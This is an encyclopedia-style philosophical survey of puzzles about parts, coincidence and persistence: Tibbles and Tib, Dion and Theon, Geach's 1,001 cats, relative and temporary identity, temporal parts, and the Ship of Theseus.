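Burke raised a harder case in 1994. Suppose that Dion loses everything except his head and stays conscious for a moment. He now seems to coincide with his head, and anyone who accepts that people have feet can hardly deny that they have heads. Carmichael replies that an organism, like a tornado, depends on a continuing event and has as its parts whatever takes part in that event. On this view, the blood cells and electrical current inside the head are parts of Dion but not of the head, which loses nothing when the current stops. So even after the beheading, Dion and his head do not have quite the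 same parts.

The reply is ingenious, but it works only for living things. In *Ordinary Undetached Parts*, Mooney describes a dead, dried-out tree that consists of a trunk and one small branch. If the branch comes off, the tree seems to coincide with its trunk, and there is no longer any sap or current to distinguish them. A jar that loses its lid raises the same problem. Mooney, who is sympathetic to Carmichael, proposes that the tree ceases to exist and the trunk, which was not a tree before, becomes one. A tree with many branches survives losing one, because it does not then coincide with one of its ordinary parts. This view accepts that tails and trunks exist and avoids coincidence, but it implies that a tree sometimes ceases to exist when it loses a small branch.

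### Potential parts and the severed tail

A milder way of denying that Tib exists at t1 goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas. On this view, which Varzi calls the Doctrine of Potential Parts, an attached part is only a potential object that would become actual if detached. So at t1 the cat could be divided in various ways, but neither Tib nor the tail exists as an actual object.

The cut could plausibly bring the tail into existence as a separate thing, but Tib is harder to explain. If the cut produces a new object, Tib, then Tib coincides with Tibbles at t3, which the doctrine was supposed to prevent. If "Tib" at t3 is just another name for Tibbles, the cut has produced nothing new on the mat, since Tibbles existed before it. A defender should probably take the second option and say that only the tail is new.

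Varzi's main objection is that the puzzle has a twin. Suppose the tail comes off undamaged and lies beside the mat. Let Tib+Tail be the whole that consists of Tib and the tail, wherever they are. Each of these statements is plausible:

1. At t3, Tibbles is not Tib+Tail. He weighs 3.9 kg and is in one piece, while Tib+Tail weighs 4.0 kg and is in two.
2. Tib+Tail at t1 is the same thing as Tib+Tail at t3, since none of it has gone missing.
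3. Tibbles at t1 is the same cat as Tibbles at t3.
4. At t1, Tibbles is Tib+Tail. They have the same matter and fill the same place.

By transitivity, (2), (3) and (4) imply that Tibbles is Tib+Tail at t3, which contradicts (1).

The doctrine does not help here, because it concerns attached parts, and Tib+Tail at t1 is the whole cat. Even if neither Tib nor the tail is an actual object at t1, Tibbles, the whole they would make up, exists then. The doctrine also gives no reason why Tib+Tail should cease to exist when its two pieces separate. That scattered wholes are merely potential too would be a separate claim, and it conflicts with the ordinary belief in scattered objects such as bikinis and three-volume books.

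Varzi concludes that a theory of parts also needs a theory of wholes. He considers Barry Smith's proposal that a genuine object has a complete physical boundary, which neither the attached Tib nor the scattered Tib+Tail has. This would solve both puzzles. But a cat, magnified enough, is a swarm of particles, and Varzi suspects that we draw its outline ourselves, as we join stars into constellations.

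### Chisholm: Tibbles does not survive

Mereological essentialism, the view that a thing cannot exist without every one of its parts, solves both of Varzi's puzzles because it makes statement (3) false in each. On this view, the cat with a tail ceases to exist when the tail comes off.

Roderick Chisholm defended this view in the 1970s with the example of a table improvised from a stump and a board. Someone could have made a very similar table from the same stump and a different board. But Chisholm thought it would not have been this table, because this one can only be made from this stump and this board. The same should hold for anything with parts.

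To explain why we nevertheless say that Tibbles survives, Chisholm borrowed a distinction from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. The cat who comes home from the vet's is the same cat who went only in a "loose and popular" sense, not in a "strict and philosophical" one. What we call Tibbles is a succession of objects, each with slightly different parts from the one before, and we treat them as one cat because each grows out of the last. The debtor in Epicharmus would be right that, strictly speaking, somebody else took out the loan, but he would still owe the money, because a debt requires only loose identity.

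A problem for Chisholm's view is that cats shed hair and skin all day, so no cat strictly lasts a minute, and neither does Tib. Chisholm was also unwilling to say that people last only in the loose sense, so he concluded that a person cannot be identical with a body that gains and loses parts. This makes people a large exception to his account of tables and cats.

### Burke: Tib does not survive

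Michael Burke revived Chrysippus's verdict that the part perishes. *Tibbles the cat* (Burke 1996) bases that verdict on Aristotelian essentialism, the view that each thing belongs to a kind that it cannot leave while it exists. *Dion, Theon, and the many-thinkers problem* (Burke 2004) sets out the argument for Dion and Theon, and a parallel argument applies to the cat.

1. No proper part of a cat is itself a cat. So at t1 Tib is not a cat.
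2. Whatever is a cat is a cat for as long as it exists, and whatever is not a cat can never become one.
3. Two things cannot coincide. So only one thing fills the cat-shaped place on the mat at t3, and it is a cat.
4. If Tib survived, it would be that thing, and something that was not a cat would have become one.
5. So Tib has perished, and the survivor is Tibbles.

The thing on the mat at t3 is also a lump of feline tissue, and one could ask why it has the history of a cat and not that of a lump. Burke answers that when a thing belongs to two kinds, one of them is dominant and determines what the thing can survive. The dominant kind is the one that brings with it the wider range of properties. A lump of tissue need only have certain physical properties, while a cat must also be alive and able to perceive. "Cat" therefore dominates "lump of tissue", and the thing on the mat existed before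 t2, when it had a tail. It is also a lump of tissue, but it is not the lump that was Tib.

Burke treats statues the same way. As Lowe (1995) explains, Burke identifies a copper statue with the piece of copper that composes it and says that they came into existence together. On this view, the piece of copper the sculptor started with no longer exists, although all of its atoms are still there.

In *Tibbles the Cat*, Harold Noonan (1999) extends Burke's solution to a variant of the story that Burke had suggested, and argues that the result is too implausible to accept. The beheading case shows how far the reasoning can lead. If Dion survives for a moment as a living head, Burke's premises imply that the head he had before perished when the rest of him was cut away, even though heads are familiar objects and this one lost none of its parts.

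Another critic, Jim Stone, suggested that Theon might survive by becoming a man, since so little about him has changed. Burke asks which man he would become. If Theon becomes Dion, two things have become one, and if he becomes someone else, two men are in the same place.

Burke also tries to make it less strange that Tib perishes. He thinks we are misled because we picture the shape and the matter, which stay the same, and forget about the mind. At t1 only Tibbles, not Tib, feels hungry. Since the thing on the mat at t3 feels hungry, it differs from Tib mentally, which matters much more than being separated from a tail.

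Olson had already objected to this in 1995. If Tib is not conscious at t1, then two things could be almost exactly alike inside with only one of them conscious. And a rule that no part of a conscious being is conscious does not settle whether Tib or Tibbles is the conscious one. If Tib were conscious, the rule would imply that Tibbles is not, because Tib is part of Tibbles.

In 2004 Burke gave some reasons for choosing the whole. Dion is an organism, whereas Theon is not. Whoever feels sensations in Theon also feels them in the foot, and whoever can move Theon at will can move the foot too. It would be odd if the subject of those sensations did not include the foot. Burke adds that Theon contains thoughts, because the brain events that constitute them happen inside it, but does not think them. Similarly, when Dion is deciding whether to go for a walk, the decision happens inside the universe,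 but nobody supposes that the universe is deciding.

This distinction usefully answers Olson's complaint that nothing favours the whole over the part, but the argument still depends heavily on the assumption that only one thing thinks with Dion's brain. Burke compares the case to a horse race, where a tiny lead is enough to win because there is only one prize. If there can be more than one thinker, the differences he lists are probably too slight to show that Theon doesn't think.

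### Whether the dispute is about anything

Everyone in this debate can agree on where each particle was at t1 and where it is at t3, so some philosophers suspect that the dispute is only about words. Noonan ends his reply to Burke by allowing that perhaps no solution is correct, and that we can say what we like as long as we are clear about the facts.

Eli Hirsch has developed this suspicion into a theory. He counts a dispute as verbal if each side ought to admit that the other speaks the truth in its own language. When van Inwagen denies that there are tails, a believer in tails can take him to mean that no tail is a living thing or a single particle, which is true. Van Inwagen can take "there is a tail" to mean that some particles are arranged tailwise, which is also true. Hirsch thinks the only remaining question is which of these languages is English. He answers that it is the believer's,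 because we should interpret ordinary speakers so that most of what they say is true, and they say that cats have tails and can survive losing them.

Olson's argument is the hardest to treat as a dispute about the word "thing", because whether one or two things on the mat are hungry does not seem to depend on what that word means.

Ted Sider rejects Hirsch's view that all such languages are equally good. He imagines a world that is red on one side and blue on the other, whose inhabitants divide it along a diagonal and have words only for the two mixed regions. Everything they say may be true, but they have missed the real division, which is between red and blue. Sider thinks that "there is" can likewise match the structure of the world well or badly. Philosophers can agree to use it in whatever sense matches best, and then ask whether Tib exists in that sense. This reply works only if there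 is one best sense. If several are tied for best, and Tib exists in some of them but not in others, then Hirsch is right about Tib.

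## Identity and persistence: relative identity, temporary identity and temporal parts

Some philosophers accept that both Tib and Tibbles are on the mat at t3, but revise what it means for things to be the same or to last. Peter Geach denied that there is a single identity relation. André Gallois denied that identity is permanent, and David Lewis denied that a cat is wholly present at each moment of his life.

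### Geach's 1,001 cats

In the version of the puzzle that Geach printed in 1980, Tibbles sits alone on the mat with his tail and at least 1,000 hairs. Let c be the largest continuous mass of feline tissue on the mat, c1 all of c except the first hair, c2 all of c except the second, and so on. *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* gives the argument in Geach's own words, and its steps are these:

1. If someone plucked out the first hair, c1 would clearly be a cat.
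2. Plucking out a hair does not create a cat.
3. So c1 is already a cat, and so are c2, c3 and the rest.
4. Counting c itself, there are at least 1,001 cats on the mat.

Geach answers that the number of cats on the mat is the number of different cats, and that c, c13 and c279 are all the same cat, although they are different lumps of feline tissue. He thought that "the same" always needs a noun to complete it. *Identity and Cardinality* (Alston and Bennett 1984) quotes him as calling a bare statement that x is identical with y either shorthand for "x is the same A as y" or "a vague expression of a half-formed thought". He modelled his view on Gottlob Frege's observation that nobody can say how many there are in a pile of playing cards without knowing whether to count cards or packs.

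This also offers a way out of the puzzle about Tib, because no single noun makes all the premises true. If Tib and Tibbles are the same cat at t1, the Difference premise is false of cats. They are different lumps of tissue at t1, but nothing on the mat at t3 is the same lump as the one that included the tail, so Cat's survival is false of lumps. The contradiction arises only if we switch from one noun to the other partway through the argument. Someone who thinks that no part of a cat is a cat can say instead that Tib and Tibbles are the same cat at t3 but were not the same thing of any kind at t1.

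### The price of relative identity

The main objection to relative identity is that it conflicts with Leibniz's Law. Tib is lighter than Tibbles at t1, so things that are the same cat can differ in weight. Burke asked what the one cat weighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a puppy and the old dog he becomes are the same dog, and that it makes no sense to ask what that one dog weighs either. But the question about the dog makes sense once we add a date, which does not help with Tib and Tibbles because they differ in weight at the same time.

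Weight is one exception, and being the same lump of tissue as Tibbles is another. Tibbles has this property, so if "same cat" obeyed the law, anything that is the same cat as Tibbles would have it too. Tib is the same cat as Tibbles, but at t1 it is not the same lump of tissue.

Believers in relative identity still need a restricted version of Leibniz's law, since if x and y are the same dog and x is a Dalmatian, y must be a Dalmatian. Some relations in mathematics also preserve only certain properties. For example, call two whole numbers congruent if their difference is a multiple of 3. Replacing a number in a sum or product with a congruent one gives a congruent result, but 2 and 11 are congruent and only 2 is even. Philosophers have done little to work out which properties x and y must share if they are the same cat.

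Set theory makes it hard to deny that there is absolute identity. Members x and y of a set are absolutely identical if every subset of that set contains both of them or neither. The set whose members are Tib and Tibbles at t1 has a subset that contains only Tib, so Tib and Tibbles are absolutely distinct. Anyone who agrees with Geach must find something wrong with this definition, although it uses only standard set theory.

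Geach argued that a relation that counts as identity in one language may not be identity in a richer one. If speakers of a language cannot distinguish between people with the same income, they may treat two people as one. But to describe this case, we have to assume that there were two people all along. Geach also suggested that a theory of rational numbers could treat the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number without introducing infinite sets of fractions. However, the rule for when x/y and u/v are the same, xv = yu, already contains an identity sign.

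A weaker version of the view keeps absolute identity and adds relations such as "same cat". This avoids the trouble with set theory, but Tib and Tibbles are then absolutely distinct objects in the same place at t3. The weaker version therefore accepts coincidence, as the constitution view does, and differs from that view mainly in how it counts cats.

Relative identity also faces a difficulty about names. Alston and Bennett argue that if "a" and "b" each pick out one thing, it is already settled whether they are the same thing, and no noun such as "coin" is needed. Suppose you melt down a gold coin and make a new one from it. A visitor who saw the old coin asks whether this is the same as what you showed him before, and you say that it is the same gold but a different coin. Alston and Bennett take your answer to mean only that his "this" could refer to the gold or to the coin. In *Relativizing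 identity*, Molto (2019) defends Geach against the related charge that his theory cannot make sense of basic semantic notions.

In *Many, but almost one* (first published in 1993), Lewis (1999) agrees that we sometimes count by a relation other than identity. If you hold up Monday's and Tuesday's copies of a newspaper and ask whether they are the same, he does not know what to say until you add "newspaper", "issue" or "copy". But he is just as unsure whether c and c13 are the same cat as whether they are the same lump of feline tissue. This seems right, and it weakens Geach's solution, which depends on those two questions having different answers.

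### Temporary identity

A simpler description of the accident is that Tib and Tibbles were two things and became one. This view rejects the permanence of identity but keeps the other premises. The obvious objection is that it violates Leibniz's Law, because at t3 it is true of Tibbles, but not of Tib, that it once had a tail.

George Myro replied in the 1980s by restricting the law so that it does not apply to properties such as having once had a tail. Sider (2001), in *Review of André Gallois, Occasions of Identity*, objects that if two things share only some of their properties, it is hard to believe that the relation between them is identity. Gallois's 1998 book offers a defence that leaves no properties out. His version of the law is that if x and y are identical at a time t, then whatever is true of x at t is true of y at t. He then accepts all of the following:

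- At t3, Tib is Tibbles.
- At t1, Tibbles has a tail.
- At t1, Tib does not have a tail.

The law applies to what is true at t3, while the statements about tails concern t1. To get a contradiction, we need what Sider calls the transfer principle, which says that if something is true at t1, then at every other time it is true that it was true at t1. Gallois rejects this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on his view we cannot infer from Tib's having had a tail earlier that the earlier Tib had one. This view is consistent but very odd, since it makes the facts about t1 depend on the time from which we consider them.

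Sider thinks temporary identity also fits badly with the B-theory, a common view of time on which past, present and future things are equally real and a complete description of the world never changes. Such a description would include the fact that Tibbles has a tail at t1 and Tib does not, which seems enough to make them two things without qualification. Sider believes temporary identity is compatible with presentism, the view that only present things exist, but he thinks there are good reasons to reject presentism.

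Another problem concerns transitivity. If an amoeba divides, Gallois can say that the two resulting amoebae were identical before the division. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes Gallois's general advice: "When told that an identity holds always ask at what time". But Ralf Bader described a case in which this advice does not help. Two amoebae, B and D, each divide, and one half of B fuses with one half of D. This leaves three amoebae: A, which came only from B; E, which came only from D; and C, which came from both. Before the division, A was identical with C because both were B, and C was identical with E because both were D. So A should have been identical with E, but A was B, E was D, and B and D were two different amoebae. Tibbles does not divide or fuse, but a theory of identity should also cover things that do. Donald Baxter, who builds on Gallois's theory, also thinks that its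 explanation is incomplete at a crucial point.

### Baber's fusion

Baber (2024), in *The Puzzle of Dion and Theon Solved*, tries to keep the attractive description of the case as two things becoming one, but without temporary identity. Baber proposes that names can refer to different things at different times. Before the amputation, "Dion" and "Theon" refer to two overlapping individuals. Afterwards, both refer to one man, whom Baber calls Footless. "Dion is Theon" is therefore false before the amputation and true afterwards, although no two individuals have become identical.

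The proposal adapts a semantics that Schwarz published in 2014. A phrase such as "at t1" shifts a name's reference from the thing it now names to that thing's counterpart at t1. Footless has two counterparts at t1, Dion and Theon. So "At t1, Footless was Dion" and "At t1, Footless was Theon" are both true, but on different choices of counterpart. No single choice makes Dion and Theon the same at t1, so the contradiction does not follow.

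Schwarz did not intend this semantics for cases like the statue and the clay, where the two things have different persistence conditions. Baber replies that Theon is a "proto-person", something with everything it takes to be a person except, possibly, not being part of a larger one, and that proto-persons have the same persistence conditions as persons. Likewise, what makes something the same train does not depend on whether it is going north or south. If this is right, Tib is a proto-cat, and at t3 it becomes a cat. But if Tib is a particular mass of tissue, its persistence conditions differ from those of Tibbles, and the solution does not apply.

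Baber describes the solution as metaphysically innocent, since it does not require temporal parts or any other theory of how things persist. This is also its weakness, because although it shows how everyone's sentences about Dion and Theon can be true together, Footless cannot be strictly identical with both of the earlier individuals. If he is strictly identical with Dion, then Theon's survival is something less than identity, and if he is identical with neither, the same is true of Dion's survival as well.

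### Tibbles as a long object

Four-dimensionalism is the other popular way to explain how Tibbles can change his weight, besides making the time part of the property. It holds that a cat is spread out in time as a road is spread out in space. Interstate 5 runs through Washington, Oregon and California, but each state contains only a segment of it. Similarly, each day of Tibbles's life contains only a temporal part of him. A temporal part of Tibbles during some period is a part of him that exists only during that period and overlaps everything that is part of him then. On this view, Tibbles changes his weight by having an earlier part that weighs 4.0 kg and a later part that weighs 3.9 kg.

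Lewis describes two roads, the Chester A. Arthur Parkway and Route 137, that merge for a stretch. A man who wants to know how many roads he must cross there counts one, because the two roads share that stretch. On the four-dimensional view, Tib and Tibbles are like these roads. At t1, Tib's temporal part is only a portion of Tibbles's, but after t2 they share every temporal part. We count one cat on the mat at t3 for the same reason that the man counts one road.

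Tib and Tibbles are never identical, because only Tibbles has earlier parts with a tail. But at any moment after t2 they share a single temporal part, which fills the place and weighs 3.9 kg. Sider, in *Coinciding objects*, quotes Katherine Hawley's comparison with conjoined twins who share a hand and can both be in the same glove without jostling for space. Four-dimensionalists can therefore explain coincidence better than the constitution view can, since partial overlap is familiar and Tib and Tibbles differ in the parts they do not share.

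Lewis uses the same idea against Geach. Plucking out the first hair does not create a cat, but it does not follow that c1 was a cat already. The plucking changes c1 from a mere part of the cat Tibbles into the whole of Tibbles, and from then on c1 and Tibbles have the same temporal parts.

However, this does not help when Tibbles sheds, because hairs loosen gradually until only the surrounding hairs hold them in place. For a while, it is unclear whether they are still parts of the cat. If all 1,000 hairs are in this state, then c and the other 1,000 candidates have an equal claim to be Tibbles now, whatever happens later. There are far more than 1,001 candidates, since any combination of loose hairs could be left out. Lewis regards this as an instance of Peter Unger's "problem of the many", which also arises for clouds with no sharp edge.

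He offers two solutions and combines them. One is that we have never decided exactly which candidate the word "cat" applies to. However we decided, there would be exactly one cat on the mat, so it is true that there is one, although nobody can say which candidate it is. The other is that all the candidates are cats, but they overlap almost completely, so they are "almost one". A tail is a larger difference than a hair, but a firmly attached tail is clearly part of the cat, so Tib is not one of the candidates at t1. Shedding raises a problem about vagueness that remains even if temporal parts solve the puzzle about the tail.

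Frank Jackson's work inspired a different objection to four-dimensionalism. On this view, no momentary part of Tibbles is identical with any earlier one, so his matter seems to be replaced at every moment. If physicists disagreed about whether all matter in the universe really is replaced in this way, experiments should settle the question, not a theory of what it is for a cat to persist.

### Momentary cats and lifelong coincidence

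Sider and Hawley defend a variant in which ordinary names refer to momentary stages rather than to objects extended in time. Tibbles will be on the mat in ten minutes if a suitably related stage, his counterpart, is on the mat then. At t3, "Tib" and "Tibbles" refer to the same stage, so there is strictly one cat on the mat. Whether that stage "once had a tail" depends on which earlier stages count as its counterparts. It has counterparts with tails when considered as a cat, but not when considered as Tib. Counting cats is simpler than on Lewis's view, but the thing we call Tibbles lasts only an instant and survives only by having counterparts.

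Sharing only some temporal parts cannot explain how two things coincide for as long as they exist, as Gibbard's lump of clay, Lumpl, and statue, Goliath, do. They share all their temporal parts, so a four-dimensionalist who thinks that things with the same parts are identical must say that they are one thing. The four-dimensionalist must then explain why it seems that Lumpl, but not Goliath, could have survived being squashed.

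Lewis's answer is counterpart theory, applied to other possible worlds instead of other times. On this theory, something could have survived squashing if and only if a counterpart of it survives squashing in some possible world. A counterpart is a different thing that resembles it in the relevant ways. When we call the object "Lumpl", its counterparts are things that resemble it as a lump, and some of these survive. When we call it "Goliath", its counterparts are things that resemble it as a statue, and none of these survive. So it can be true that Lumpl could have survived and Goliath could not, even though they are a single object. Lewis's reply to Johnston relies on this theory.

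This answer is coherent, but it reduces the need for temporal parts. If the choice of name can affect what "could have survived" means, it may also affect what "once had a tail" means. Baber relies on a similar idea without assuming that cats have temporal parts.

### The ship of Theseus

The ancient writer Plutarch describes a ship that had belonged to the hero Theseus. As its planks wore out, people replaced them, until none of the originals remained. Plutarch reports that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added that someone might collect the old planks and put them back together in their original arrangement. We can call the ship with the new planks Repaired and the one with the old planks Reassembled.

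Ships survive gradual repair, so Repaired seems to be the original. Things also survive being taken apart and put back together, as a soldier's rifle does when he strips it for cleaning, so Reassembled seems to be the original too. By transitivity, Repaired is then Reassembled, which is impossible, since they are in different places.

Like the puzzle about Tibbles, the Ship of Theseus puzzle combines plausible claims about survival with the transitivity of identity. But Tib and Tibbles start as two things and seem to become one, whereas the original ship seems to become two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if both later ships existed at the start, there were two ships in one place. Another difference is that Repaired and Reassembled are both ships, whereas Tib is arguably not a cat at t1.

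This last difference makes Burke's dominant kinds much less useful. His rule implies that the original was a ship first and a collection of planks second, but we can't use it to choose between Repaired and Reassembled, because neither belongs to a more dominant kind.

Wiggins's principle S* rules out two ships being in one place at the start, so at most one of the later ships can be the original, but S* does not determine which. In 1967 Wiggins favoured Repaired, because a more continuous path through space and time connects it to the original. Defenders of constitution can add that Reassembled is made of the original planks without being the original ship. But it is unclear why continuity should count for more than having the same parts in the same arrangement.

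Mooney calls Reassembled a replica. For Chisholm, Repaired is the original only in the loose and popular sense, and whether Reassembled is strictly the original depends on whether a thing can still exist, or exist again, after its parts have been scattered. A "best candidate" theorist can say that neither ship is the original because they are equally good candidates. But then whether Repaired is the original depends on what happened to the discarded planks, since it would have been the only candidate, and so the original, if nobody had saved them.

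Nicholas Griffin used relative identity to say that Repaired is the same ship as the original but a different collection of planks, while Reassembled is the same collection but a different ship. This avoids the contradiction, but it gives no reason to count Repaired, rather than Reassembled, as the original ship.

Applying "same ship" repeatedly also causes a problem. Suppose we swap the straps and then the soles of a new sandal and a worn one, each made of only a strap and a sole. If a sandal always survives the replacement of one part, the new sandal now consists entirely of worn parts. But it seems that we have simply taken two sandals apart and put each back together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests comparing ships with a fixed standard. Relative to the original, a ship with one new plank is the same ship, but Repaired, with all its planks new, is not. "Same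 ship" is still transitive as long as the standard stays fixed, but we cannot change the standard after each repair. On this proposal, Reassembled has the better claim to be the original ship, contrary to Griffin's verdict.

Temporary identity describes the ships more naturally than it does the cat. On this view, Repaired and Reassembled were identical at the start and are distinct now, so only one ship set out. But Gallois must again deny that what was true of each ship then is still true of it now.

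For four-dimensionalists, the whole history is shaped like a Y. One long ship consists of the stem and the branch leading to Repaired, and another of the stem and the branch leading to Reassembled. They share their early temporal parts, as Tib and Tibbles share their later ones. Two ships were therefore in one place at the start, which strictly violates S*, but we count them as one ship, as we count one road where two have merged. On the stage view, there was only one ship at the start, and it would later be each of the two. Neither version settles which long ship people meant by "the ship of Theseus" before anyone replaced a plank, and Lewis's account of the shedding cat suggests that they had never decided.
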